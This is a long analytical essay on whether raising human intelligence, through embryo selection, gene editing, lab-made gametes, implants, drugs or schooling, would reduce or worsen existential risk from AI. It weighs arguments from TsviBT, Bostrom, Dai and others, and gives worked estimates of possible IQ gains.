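TsviBT tentatively replies that strategic competence needs high intelligence together with other, unknown traits. More intelligence would greatly help people who have those traits, but it is a poor substitute for them. On this view, the number of highly intelligent people still matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 10,000 of 7 million highly intelligent people, or 700, has the other traits. Ten times as many highly intelligent people would then include 7,000 good strategists. But there would also be ten times as many highly intelligent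 people without the traits, some of them building AI, so the extra strategists would have to make a difference through sheer numbers.

TsviBT also answers more broadly that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so improving them takes more brainpower too. This answer is too convenient because it could turn almost any evidence against amplification into an argument for it.

A few brilliant individuals may have little influence in politics. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. It also suggests that intelligence benefits a society more than the individual. If so, modest gains across a whole population might improve regulation more than a few geniuses would. But the evidence is a comparison of average IQ between countries, which is weak because the samples differ in quality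 and wealth and schooling affect the scores.

### What a pause is for

Anyone who wants a pause in AI development has to say what should happen during it. Ordinary researchers could use the extra years to work on alignment if they mainly lack time, and augmentation would then be helpful but not essential. But if they mainly lack ability, they might spend decades without getting much closer to a solution. TsviBT, Yudkowsky and Soares believe the main shortage is ability, which is why they want augmentation.

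People could also use the time to work on problems other than alignment. *Wei Dai's Shortform* lists several that would remain even if AI never took over, and Dai thinks people probably can't solve at least one of them without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. Looking after the welfare of AI systems may require understanding consciousness. Defending people against manipulation by AI may require progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it can reach reliable answers. AGI may also concentrate power in a way that no policy can fix. Greater intelligence might not help with that last problem, but able people have been stuck on questions like the first two for a very long time.

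AI might answer such questions instead. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether the wisdom of AI systems will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, people can't safely leave the philosophy to AI, which strengthens the case for making people smarter during a pause. Otherwise, a pause might delay AI's help with the philosophy.

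Bostrom's book also contains an argument against slowing AI down. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, so starting the research earlier leaves more time to prepare. This was reasonable in 2014, but that effort now exists, and a pause would give people more time to respond to it.

Augmentation might help a pause last by supplying some of the benefits people would otherwise want from AI and by improving the judgement of those who enforce it. But if augmentation has to begin with children, the people who agree on the pause and enforce it for the first couple of decades will be no smarter than people are today. If strategic competence is as scarce as Dai thinks, they may fail before anyone smarter can help.

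## How could augmentation make the danger worse?

People clever enough to prevent a disaster with AI may also bring it forward. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that cognitive enhancement would "hasten the day when machines overtake us", because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought it better on balance for more competent people to manage the transition, even if it came somewhat earlier. Critics doubt that the extra competence would make up for the lost time.

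### A race between AI and alignment

Augmentation would have to speed up alignment research more than AI research for alignment to be solved in time, and an example with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose at today's pace dangerous AI is 15 years away and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. Augmented researchers start work in year 5, when AI has 10 years of work left and alignment has 25. From then on, they multiply the speed of AI research by c and the speed of alignment research by a. Dangerous AI then arrives in year 5 + 10/c and the alignment solution in year 5 + 25/a. Alignment is solved first only if 25/a is smaller than 10/c, so a must be more than 2.5 times c.

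| From year 5 onwards | c | a | Dangerous AI | Alignment solved | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | Year 15 | Year 30 | AI |
| Augmentation doubles both speeds | 2 | 2 | Year 10 | Year 17.5 | AI |
| Augmentation doubles AI's speed and multiplies alignment's by six | 2 | 6 | Year 10 | Year 9.2 | Alignment |
| Augmentation doubles both, and a halt cuts AI's speed by two thirds | 2/3 | 2 | Year 20 | Year 17.5 | Alignment |
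| The same halt without augmentation | 1/3 | 1 | Year 35 | Year 30 | Alignment |

Doubling both speeds halves the gap between the two dates, but AI still comes first, as it would after any equal speed-up.

With a halt, alignment research finishes before AI research whether or not anyone is augmented. The margin is five years without augmentation but only two and a half with it, because augmented people also speed up whatever AI research the halt fails to stop. The benefit of augmentation is that the halt can be shorter. Researchers solve alignment 12.5 years after the halt begins instead of 25, and governments might manage to keep up the shorter halt but not the longer one.

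The later augmentation arrives, the more it has to favour alignment over AI development for alignment to be finished first. If augmented researchers start in year 10, AI has five years of work left and alignment has 20, so a/c, the ratio of the alignment speedup to the AI speedup, has to be greater than 4. If they start in year 14, AI has one year left and alignment has 16, so the ratio has to be greater than 16.

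The example is too optimistic about alignment in one way, because it treats the two lines of research as separate. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT points out that an aligned AI powerful enough to end the danger would probably need the same kind of advances as an unaligned one. Finishing the alignment research first would then not be enough, because someone would still have to build the safe system before anyone else used those advances carelessly.

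### Which research would speed up most

TsviBT's January 2026 essay divides capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more able, whatever their goals) into two rough kinds. Large training projects apply far more computing power to ideas that already work. TsviBT thinks these projects are the most likely to set off a sudden, runaway increase in AI ability at any given moment. Theoretical research looks for new ideas and does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

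Theoretical research mostly lacks difficult ideas, so smarter people would speed it up a great deal. It is also hard to police, because a theorist needs only an ordinary computer and some colleagues, not the chips, electricity and cooling that inspectors can detect at a large data centre. Nor is it clear which theories a regulator should forbid.

Large AI training projects depend less on difficult ideas, but augmentation could still help them indirectly. They offer money and status, and they could recruit enhanced people more deliberately than other fields do. Able people still join these projects after years of public warnings about AI, which suggests that enhanced children who grow up hearing the same warnings and are later offered the same salaries might join too. Developers could also hurry if they expected augmentation, for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them.

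Augmentation could weaken the plan to halt AI and then enhance people. A halt enforced through chips and data centres would mostly restrain large projects. It would hardly affect theoretical research, which augmentation would speed up, and a new theory might reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs.

Extra people may also help alignment less than they help capabilities research. AI developers can always see what present systems do badly, try many remedies at once and combine the ones that work. A new training method, for example, may improve many different designs. Developers can also borrow small advances from hardware, mathematics and neuroscience. Alignment researchers often can't test their ideas properly, since the worst problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet. Their findings are also often reasons why some approach will fail.

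TsviBT compares this with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computer scientists have proved that whole families of strategies cannot settle it. Someone who doesn't know those results will probably waste years on a doomed approach.

The race in year 5 can illustrate how much the difficulty of dividing up alignment research could matter. Suppose augmentation doubles the number of able researchers in both fields without making any of them better than the best people today. Suppose also that 20 of alignment's 25 remaining years go on ideas that have to come one after another, so researchers can share out only the other five. Doubling their number leaves 22.5 years of work, so a is about 1.1. If AI developers can share out eight of their ten remaining years, doubling their number leaves six, and c is about 1.7. The ratio a/c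 is then about 0.7, far below the 2.5 that alignment needs. It would rise much only if researchers got through the difficult sequence of ideas faster or found a way around it.

Augmentation might speed up regulation least of all, because persuading the public and negotiating rules takes patient explanation, people need time to absorb bad news, and most people now alive would not be enhanced. TsviBT worries about a threshold beyond which regulators lose control altogether, and compares it with tax evasion and media piracy.

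Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives two reasons to expect the opposite. The first, which TsviBT also gives, is that alignment depends more on brainpower than building AI does. TsviBT describes the large training projects as relying on computing power as much as on insight, which partly supports this reason. The second is that more capable people should be quicker to see that the alignment problem needs solving.

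But Bostrom's reasons only suggest that a would be larger than c, and in the example a has to be two and a half times as large. Nobody has measured either number. TsviBT also replies, as with wisdom, that steering clever people away from dangerous research is itself a problem that needs more brainpower, and doubts the sincerity of critics who don't spend their time trying to fix it. That is unfair, because critics can be right about a danger without working to fix it.

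### Brain research that ends up in AI

Augmentation could also bring dangerous AI closer if AI developers use what scientists learn about the brain. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a "technology coupling", in which developing one technology tends strongly to produce another, either as a necessary step towards the first or as an obvious next use of it. Hurrying a good technology makes no sense if a terrible one has to come before it or will come straight after it.

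Bostrom's main example is whole brain emulation. Scientists might learn enough to imitate parts of the brain long before they could copy a whole person. AI developers could then build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing anyone's character or values. In the Conversation article, Bostrom says that research on emulation would "probably spill over" in this way. He considers neuromorphic AI especially dangerous because its makers could succeed without really understanding it. Eth (2017), which compares the safety of three routes to AGI, likewise describes neuromorphic AGI as messier than AGI built from the ground up.

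So aiming for the best outcome could produce the worst one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the future goes well 60 per cent of the time if emulation comes first, 30 per cent if AI designed from scratch does, and 10 per cent if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose also that a push for emulation leads to either emulation, with probability p, or neuromorphic AI, and that without the push people would design AI from scratch. The push is worthwhile only if 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) is greater than 0.3, so p has to be above 40 per cent. Even if emulation succeeded, someone might later build a more powerful AI, and humanity would have to survive that transition too.

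Some investors are already paying for brain research to improve AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Flourish, a start-up with its own neuroscience laboratory, hopes to design AI that uses less than a tenth of the power of today's systems. One of its founders, Thomas Reardon, earlier co-founded CTRL-Labs, whose wristband technology lets people control smart glasses with hand gestures. According to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), investors including Google Ventures had agreed to back the company. This shows that people are ready to use brain research to build better AI if they can, though not that it will work. If Flourish succeeds, a halt would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors would find it harder to spot a data centre by its electricity use.

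The severity of the spillover depends on the kind of augmentation. Researchers can link a gene variant to a slightly higher IQ while learning very little about how the brain computes, so genetic enhancement should give AI developers few ideas. An implant that moves a cursor needs only a rough reading of movement signals, but one that loads knowledge into a person's memory would require a much deeper understanding of how the brain stores thoughts. That understanding would be far more useful to AI developers.

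The neuroscience could also help alignment, as Steven Byrnes argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). Connectomics is the mapping of connections between brain cells. Byrnes thinks that the cortex and a few other regions run general learning methods, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits, including those behind human social instincts. He wants scientists to understand the social circuits first, because otherwise developers may learn how to build a powerful brain-like AI before anyone knows how to make it compassionate.

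A wiring map should help with this because it shows much more about specialised circuits than about learning. In the cortex, it mostly records what a brain has already learned and gives only indirect evidence of how the brain learned it. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, make a similar argument for mapping the deep-brain structures involved in reward, self-control and sociability. Developers now train language models partly on people's approval of their answers, which may change what a model does without giving it good motives. Studying the circuits that make people care about each other might help developers design better rewards.

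This is a good reply for one kind of project, but it doesn't cover brain research in general. Byrnes admits that almost all the researchers with a talent for algorithms are studying the cortex and other learning regions, and that the cortex is probably easier to understand, so funders would have to push against the field's present interests. The reply doesn't support emulation either. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI, and that most of the benefit of funding them early depends on an unlikely global moratorium that lasts until they are ready. If that is right, the case for mapping the deep brain is stronger than the case for trying to copy a whole brain.

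### More capable but no wiser

People are likely to enhance what they can measure, and IQ is fairly easy to measure, while wisdom has no comparable test. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT compares raising intelligence without wisdom to suddenly giving a three-year-old an adult's strength. Strength alone would be a disaster, but not much would go wrong if the child also gained an adult's self-control.

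Early users of enhancement might also tend to be more reckless or overconfident than other people, because the technology is controversial and risky, and parents of that kind might pass the attitude on to their children. A person who has always been cleverer than everyone around them may stop taking advice. If the first enhanced people mostly know each other, they may share the same mistakes about AI, and a public that is too impressed by them may let them act on those mistakes.

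Enhancement could make the danger worse if preparing for it takes experience that intelligence can't replace. In his book, Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Countries need to learn to live in peace before it arrives, which may take generations of experience, so enhancement would only bring the weapon sooner. Bostrom thinks controlling a superintelligent machine depends on theory rather than experience, so he tentatively concludes enhancement is worth having.

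But AI is partly a political problem. Even if a sound method of alignment existed, every powerful developer would have to use it, and trust between rival governments may grow about as slowly as the peace in Bostrom's example. Enhancement therefore looks better to someone who thinks the main obstacle is technical than to someone who thinks it is conflict between companies or states.

The comparison with a three-year-old is probably too pessimistic for genetic enhancement. An enhanced child would still grow up over about 20 years, with parents and teachers to correct them, so their judgement would have time to develop along with their intelligence. The comparison fits a fast-acting implant better, because an adult could gain new abilities within months while keeping their old habits. TsviBT also sees value in learning to influence traits other than intelligence, for example through good parenting,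 and in giving enhanced children a healthy intellectual culture. Both ideas are sensible, but they probably wouldn't make wisdom as easy to increase as IQ.

Dai estimates that several million people have IQs above 145. Most of them do nothing about AI risk, but most aren't building AI either, and an enhanced generation might be much the same. The danger comes from the small proportion who do go into AI. TsviBT thinks theoretical capabilities research is already far larger than alignment research, so if enhanced people chose careers in the same proportions, far more of them would speed up AI than make it safe.

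### Access, pressure and consent

New medical technology usually reaches rich people and rich countries first. The open access that TsviBT assumes would come only after an expensive early stage. If the technology became generally available ten years after the first births, the first enhanced children would have a ten-year head start on everyone else. They would also be best placed to decide how others got access.

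Inequality between countries could affect AI more directly, because a government that saw a rival raising its population's intelligence without sharing the method might rush to build AGI so as not to fall behind. Fights over who may use enhancement could also distract countries from reaching an agreement on AI. Within a country, people who had missed out on enhancement might feel they no longer had a say in the future and stop trying to influence it.

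Sharing the technology would reduce these dangers but create others. Once many people are enhanced, others may find it hard to refuse because they could lose jobs or school places. Parents might feel that they were harming a child by not enhancing them. An authoritarian government could require enhancement. TsviBT notes that a government willing to do that might also force the people it had enhanced to work on AI.

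Consent is a particular problem when the people being enhanced are children, because an embryo can't agree to anything. Defenders of reprogenetics can reply that parents already make far-reaching decisions for their children, and that extra intelligence would give a child more options. This is a reasonable answer when parents act for the child's sake, but it is less convincing if the purpose is to produce alignment researchers, because other people have then chosen the child's career before birth. TsviBT worries about parents who would enlist children in their causes, and the same worry applies to enlisting them to save the world from AI. Advocates can avoid this only by leaving enhanced children free to choose other careers, including AI development, which makes the plan less certain to work.

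The history of eugenics gives people good reason to be suspicious of reprogenetics. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom the state had labelled "feeble-minded", and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century. Defenders of reprogenetics answer that parents would choose freely and that nobody would be stopped from having children. That difference is real and worth protecting in law. But officials justified sterilisation as a benefit to society, and the case for enhancement as protection against AI also appeals to society's benefit. Pressure on parents therefore becomes easier to excuse as the danger from AI seems more urgent.

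Brain-computer interfaces avoid most of the problem with children but add a privacy problem. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) lists privacy, autonomy and inequality among the main issues with implants for healthy people. A device has to record brain activity to work, and the recordings might reveal more than the user meant to share, such as attention or mood. An employer might ask for them, or a company might train AI on them, as Pugnet proposes to do with brain signals. An interface that also writes to the brain could let whoever controls its software influence the user. This would defeat the purpose of augmentation, because the person would no longer really be deciding. Encryption, local storage and a right to switch the device off would help, but the person would still depend on the company for repairs and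 updates.

### Agar and Hughes on radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar made a more general case against very large enhancements in *Humanity's End* (2010). James Hughes, one of four writers Agar criticised in the book, summarises and answers the argument in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026). According to Hughes, Agar thinks that our values depend on what kind of beings we are, so we have no reason to want abilities that would turn us into something else. He also thinks that radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from ours, and that we would live under their rule, even if they were kind, because we would understand them too poorly to resist them or hold them to account.

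Hughes now accepts much of this argument but applies it to machines. He says enhancement has been gradual, from eyeglasses and vaccines to cochlear implants, and hasn't created a separate species. A woman with an implant for dementia is still someone's daughter, and she still votes and pays taxes. Enhanced people also arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate. He argues that superintelligent machines are arriving all at once, and that even their makers don't understand them. He proposes a "conservative immigration policy for machines", under which they could gain legal rights only as they earned people's trust.

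Hughes's reply is strong for modest or medical enhancement, and he is right that an enhanced person would start out with far more in common with us than a machine would. It is weaker as a defence of enhancing people to deal with AI. His examples mostly restore a lost ability or prevent illness, which is far less ambitious than strong amplification. He also relies on democracies to distribute enhancement fairly, although he argues in the same essay that billionaires already have superhuman power over politics and information. If so, they would be well placed to get the best enhancements first.

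The size of the gain matters for Agar's argument too. A person who went from an IQ of 100 to 145 would be no stranger than millions of people alive today, so Agar's fear of incomprehensible rulers hardly applies. But Yudkowsky and Soares hope for researchers a step or two beyond von Neumann. They would have had parents and a childhood, as Hughes would point out, but the rest of us might still be unable to check whether their plan for AI was safe.

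## How far can genetics and medicine raise human intelligence?

Most of the hopes and fears about augmentation concern gains of 30 IQ points or more, and no genetic or medical method has yet produced a gain that large in a healthy person. Parents who use IVF can already choose among embryos by predicted intelligence, which should add a few points on average. Larger gains would require growing eggs and sperm from stem cells or making hundreds of edits to one genome, and nobody can yet do either well enough to produce a healthy child.

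### Choosing among embryos

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up many small genetic effects. To build one, researchers compare the genomes and test scores of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each common variant raises or lowers the test score. If someone has xⱼ copies of variant j (0, 1 or 2) and each copy adds βⱼ, their polygenic score is the sum of βⱼxⱼ over thousands or millions of variants. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a book-length guide to changing the genomes of future children, puts the effect of nearly every variant that influences IQ at less than half a point.

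Researchers describe a score's accuracy by the share of variance it explains, which means how much of the variation between people it accounts for. The square root of that share is r, the correlation between the score and the trait. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ has an r of about 0.35. If parents choose the highest-scoring of n embryos instead of picking one at random, the expected gain in IQ points is

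gain = E(n) × r × 15/√2

E(n) is the expected value, in standard deviations above the mean, of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve. The 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points. The √2 is there because the genetic variance among embryos from the same parents is only half that of the whole population. For ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54, so the gain is 1.54 × 0.35 × 15/√2, or about 5.7 points.

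Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. With the same score, choosing from a hundred embryos would give 9.2 points, and from a thousand, 11.9. Few couples have even ten, and *superbabies putting the pieces together* estimates that a typical IVF cycle yields about five. Choosing from five gives 4.3 points, or less if the first choice fails to implant.

These figures are also too high if the score is less accurate within families than between them. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early studies picked up variants that were common in well-off families or ethnic groups but did not themselves affect the trait. Such variants help predict which of two strangers will do better on a test, but they are useless for comparing two embryos with the same parents. Researchers therefore check a score on pairs of siblings. If r were a fifth lower within families, the 5.7 points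 would fall to about 4.5. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants.

Older estimates fall on either side of this result. Gwern Branwen's cost-benefit analysis, *Embryo selection*, estimated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose from ten embryos would add about 3 points, and that a perfect score based on the same kind of common variants would add about 9.

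### What companies offer in 2026

Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, sells embryo comparisons that include predicted IQ. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, in September 2026 the company introduced a new model that uses about 7 million variants. For ten embryos, the model predicts an average gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. Parents gain only half of that, about 7.2 points, because without the test they would have picked an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one.

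Nucleus tested the model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry and reports that it explained about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability. That makes r about 0.44, for which the formula gives 7.1 points, so the company's arithmetic is correct if the 19 per cent figure is accurate. But nobody has tested the prediction on children born after this kind of selection.

The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, objected to the marketing in the same month, finding that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the ruling also covered disease risk, height and eye colour, and that Nucleus will appeal. In December the company was still offering predictions of intelligence, according to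 CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

The watchdog and the company could both be right. Suppose siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a usual estimate, and the score explains 19 per cent of the variance. Of two embryos from the same couple, the one with the higher score would then grow up to have the higher IQ about 64 per cent of the time. That is enough to produce an average gain of several points across many families, but a couple can learn very little from it about one child.

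Some critics think that even the average gain is hardly worth having. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that selecting for a continuous trait has limited use when the calculation is based on accuracy within families. A companion essay, *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, cites a study of 813 traits in which the average polygenic score explained only 1.6 per cent of the variance. Some traits are far easier to predict than others, so that average is a poor guide to IQ, but it does justify distrust of general claims about what genomes can predict.

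Professional bodies oppose selling these predictions. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that polygenic screening wasn't ready to be a clinical service, and that choosing embryos for intelligence was outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Scientists disagree, according to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026). The dispute matters less than it seems for reducing danger from AI, because even Nucleus's own figure is about a quarter of the smallest gain that counts as strong amplification.

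### Selecting again and again

By chance, only about one person in 10²³ would have a score 10 standard deviations above average, so no clinic could find such an embryo just by making more of them. Selection would have to work in rounds. In 2013, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom proposed a way to do this, called iterated embryo selection. Technicians would take stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, fertilise the eggs and select again from the new embryos. They could repeat this for several generations in the laboratory before anyone had a child.

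Each round of choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the average score by 1.54/√2, or about 1.1 standard deviations, so a gain of 10 standard deviations would take nine or ten rounds. Choosing the best of a hundred would take about six. In practice it would take more rounds, because embryos in later rounds would share more of their variants and so differ less from one another. Starting with cells from several couples would help by adding variation.

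A quicker version would skip the embryos. Meiosis is the cell division that halves the genome to make an egg or sperm. If technicians could make cells in a dish go through meiosis and then keep growing, they could pick the half-genomes with the best scores, fuse them in pairs and repeat. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT estimates that this would provide more than 10 standard deviations of selection in a few months for very roughly $100,000. Nobody has yet produced such cells.

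Another possibility is to choose whole chromosomes. Everyone has two versions of each, and a child normally gets a random mixture of the two from each parent. If technicians could instead give the child the better-scoring version every time, and 22 pairs of chromosomes mattered equally, the child's score would be about 3.7 standard deviations higher than expected. That would add about 19 IQ points if the score explains 12 per cent of the variance. This would require moving intact chromosomes between cells, which may be impossible.

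### Editing the genome instead

Editing changes DNA directly, so it can add useful variants that neither parent has. But each edit changes only one place, while selection uses information from the whole genome at once. If no variant adds more than half a point, a gain of 50 points requires at least 100 successful edits, and probably several hundred, since most variants add much less.

Researchers also often don't know which variant to edit. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a study may link a group of about five to higher IQ without showing which one is responsible. Embryo selection still works because the chosen embryo carries the whole group, but editing the wrong variant won't raise IQ. An edit can also create a combination of neighbouring variants that no living person has, which makes its safety harder to predict.

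According to the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), editing fertilised eggs still needed more efficient and specific tools, and better ways to detect unintended changes. An edit may also reach only some of an embryo's cells. It would be safer to edit stem cells in a dish, read their genomes, discard the damaged cells, and then make an egg, sperm or embryo from a good one.

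*How to Make Superbabies*, written by two founders of a company in the field, sets out a technical plan for large-scale gene editing to improve traits from diabetes risk to intelligence. Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-testing company Herasight is more cautious. He says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells embryo selection, so it has a commercial reason to think this, but hardly anyone in the field thinks editing is ready.

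### Making eggs and sperm with the right marks

Repeated selection and stem-cell editing both produce a cell with the desired genome. TsviBT thinks the main bottleneck is making a healthy baby from that cell. This is difficult because of epigenetic marks, the chemical tags on and around DNA that affect which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm have different marks at perhaps several dozen to a couple of hundred important places, and a fetus needs both sets, but a stem cell has neither.

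When epigenetic marks are wrong, embryos often fail to develop, and animals that are born may die young. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep transferred the DNA of 277 udder cells into eggs. Only 29 developed far enough to put into a ewe, and only one lamb was born. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* describes partial success as more dangerous than failure, because an animal may survive until birth and then suffer. In one review of cloned cattle, 42 per cent of calves died between birth and 150 days. In a 2018 study, two macaques cloned from adult cells were born alive, but both died within 30 hours. In a 2006 experiment, mice produced with laboratory-made sperm were abnormally large or small, and all died within five months.

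So before trying a method on people, researchers would need to know that it produces healthy babies at least as reliably as existing fertility treatment does. They would have to map the marks in natural human eggs, sperm and embryos in much more detail and then test the method on other primates.

The mouse experiments have gone furthest. In 2016 researchers in Japan turned mouse stem cells into eggs that produced healthy, fertile pups, although the method relied on supporting tissue from mouse fetuses. In June 2026 the California company Conception announced that it had made early human egg cells. The company's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes how its scientists turned blood cells into stem cells, then grew these into miniature ovaries in which the egg cells began meiosis and formed follicles, the small structures that each hold an egg.

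This is substantial progress, because earlier work on human cells mostly depended on fetal tissue or mouse cells. But Conception's eggs are still immature. The marks an egg needs are thought to appear during the next stage of growth, so the company still has to get past this bottleneck.

Lab-grown sperm are at a similar stage. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania grew human and macaque stem cells inside living mice until they became early sperm cells. Some began meiosis, but none matured fully, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. Delange (2026) warns in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* that companies may already be moving too fast.

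*Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (Vazquez, 2026) reports preliminary work on one possible shortcut, in which scientists used the cloning technique that produced Dolly the sheep to make fertilisable human eggs from skin cells. This avoids months of growth, but the DNA still comes from a skin cell, so the epigenetic problem remains. Choosing chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm would avoid that problem, since those chromosomes already have the right epigenetic marks. Another idea is to edit the stem cells that make sperm and return them to the testes, where the marks would form naturally, though unedited cells might outcompete the edited ones.

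### Would 10 standard deviations give 50 points?

TsviBT estimates the effect of strong amplification from the correlation between a genetic score and IQ. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ has a correlation of at least 1/3 with it, so ten standard deviations of selection on the score would raise IQ by 10/3, or 3.3, standard deviations, which is 50 points. With the 19 per cent that Nucleus reports, the same calculation gives 65 points.

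The first adjustment is for accuracy within families. If the correlation is a fifth lower there, the estimate falls from 50 points to 40. Several rounds of meiosis would reduce accuracy further, because they would separate some of the variants the score uses as markers from the nearby variants that affect IQ.

The larger uncertainty is whether the score still works so far above the range of the people who supplied the data. UK Biobank, the British database that many of these scores rely on, has about half a million participants, and the highest score among them should be just under 5 standard deviations above average. Probably nobody has ever reached 7. The estimate assumes that each variant still adds the same amount when thousands of others have already changed in the same direction. That assumption holds fairly well in the ordinary range, but it may fail at 10 standard deviations if, for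 example, many of the variants improve the same brain process and that process can only improve so much.

Farm animals suggest that selection can go well beyond the original range. Zuidhof and colleagues raised old and modern breeds of chicken on the same feed, and at eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much as the 1957 breed (*Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, 2014). But fast-growing chickens are prone to leg and heart trouble, even though breeders had dozens of generations to notice and correct problems. With ten rounds of selection in a dish, the intermediate generations would never develop brains, so problems with the brain could not show up before the final child. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* accepts that pushing IQ too high would cause severe physiological problems, and recommends trying large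 one-step changes in animals first.

If the correlation were 20% lower and every standard deviation beyond the fifth had only half the usual effect, the gain would be about 30 points, which still just counts as strong amplification. So TsviBT's figure doesn't have to be exactly right for the method to be worth having. But even that figure falls well short of TsviBT's goal of having many people 7 standard deviations above average. It would raise a child who would otherwise have been 2 above average to only 5.3.

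Parents would probably also want to use some of the selection to improve health. The squares of the amounts of selection applied to each trait add up to the square of the total. Suppose the total is 5 standard deviations and the genetic score for IQ has a correlation of 0.4 with IQ. Selecting only for IQ would raise it by 30 points. Using 4 standard deviations on IQ would raise it by 24 points and leave 3 for health, enough to improve three health traits by about half a standard deviation each if their scores have correlations of 0.3. The health gains seem worth giving up 6 IQ points, and they might offset some of the risks of the procedure.

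### Editing adult brains

A method that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The obvious candidate is to edit the same IQ variants into an adult's brain cells, but TsviBT gives three main reasons why this would be much harder.

Editing genes in a living person's brain is hard, first because the editing tools are difficult to deliver. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons behind a barrier that keeps out most large molecules. Current gene-editing treatments mostly work on blood cells, which doctors can take out and return, or on the liver, which readily absorbs particles from the bloodstream. The second reason is that editing tools sometimes damage DNA. A technician can discard a damaged cell in a dish, but doctors can't pick damaged neurons out of a patient's brain.

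The third reason is that many IQ variants probably act while the brain is growing. By adulthood, some of the relevant genes are inactive, and the periods when the brain most easily learns certain things have passed. As a hypothetical example, suppose 150 edits would add 30 IQ points in an embryo. In an adult, if each edit reached half of the neurons and half of the benefit depended on childhood development, the same edits would add only a quarter as much, or about 7.5 points.

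TsviBT puts an optimistic ceiling on the gain at 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. No experiment supports a gain near that size, and collecting such evidence would be slow. Researchers can use animals to find out whether the edits are safe, but animal tests would reveal little about the effect on human intelligence. To measure that, they would have to edit volunteers' genes and wait months or years to see whether their thinking improved.

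Two other ideas for adults are even more speculative. One is to find a few signalling molecules that could switch on large groups of genes and give adults back some of a child's ability to learn, much as a single hormone can change the whole body. The other is to implant more than 100 million lab-grown neurons. Smaller transplants have been tried as treatments for brain damage, but the new neurons would have to connect usefully with the old ones. Thinking may also depend more on the connections between distant parts of the brain than on the number of cells.

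### Drugs, stimulation and schooling

Milder methods, such as stimulant drugs, have at least been tested. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined trials of three stimulants. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations overall. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved it by 0.21, with larger effects on recall and sustained attention. Amphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ scale, 0.12 and 0.21 would be about 2 and 3 points, but the trials measured performance on particular tasks while the drug was active, so they don't show that anyone became more intelligent.

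The evidence for brain stimulation is weaker. Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through the scalp. *Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations From Single-Session Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Horvath, Forte and Carter, 2015) reports 59 analyses, none of which found a significant effect. Critics replied that many of the analyses combined too few studies to detect a small benefit. The analyses would probably still have detected a benefit large enough to matter for alignment research.

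Education has the best evidence of any way to raise intelligence. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) analysed data on more than 600,000 people. Some of the studies compared people before and after a country raised its school-leaving age, which helps to rule out the possibility that clever children just stay at school longer. An extra year of education raised test scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points, depending on the type of study, and the benefit seemed to last into old age. Some of the gain may be in skills that the tests happen to reward. People also cannot keep adding years of education indefinitely, and most of those who might work on alignment already have many.

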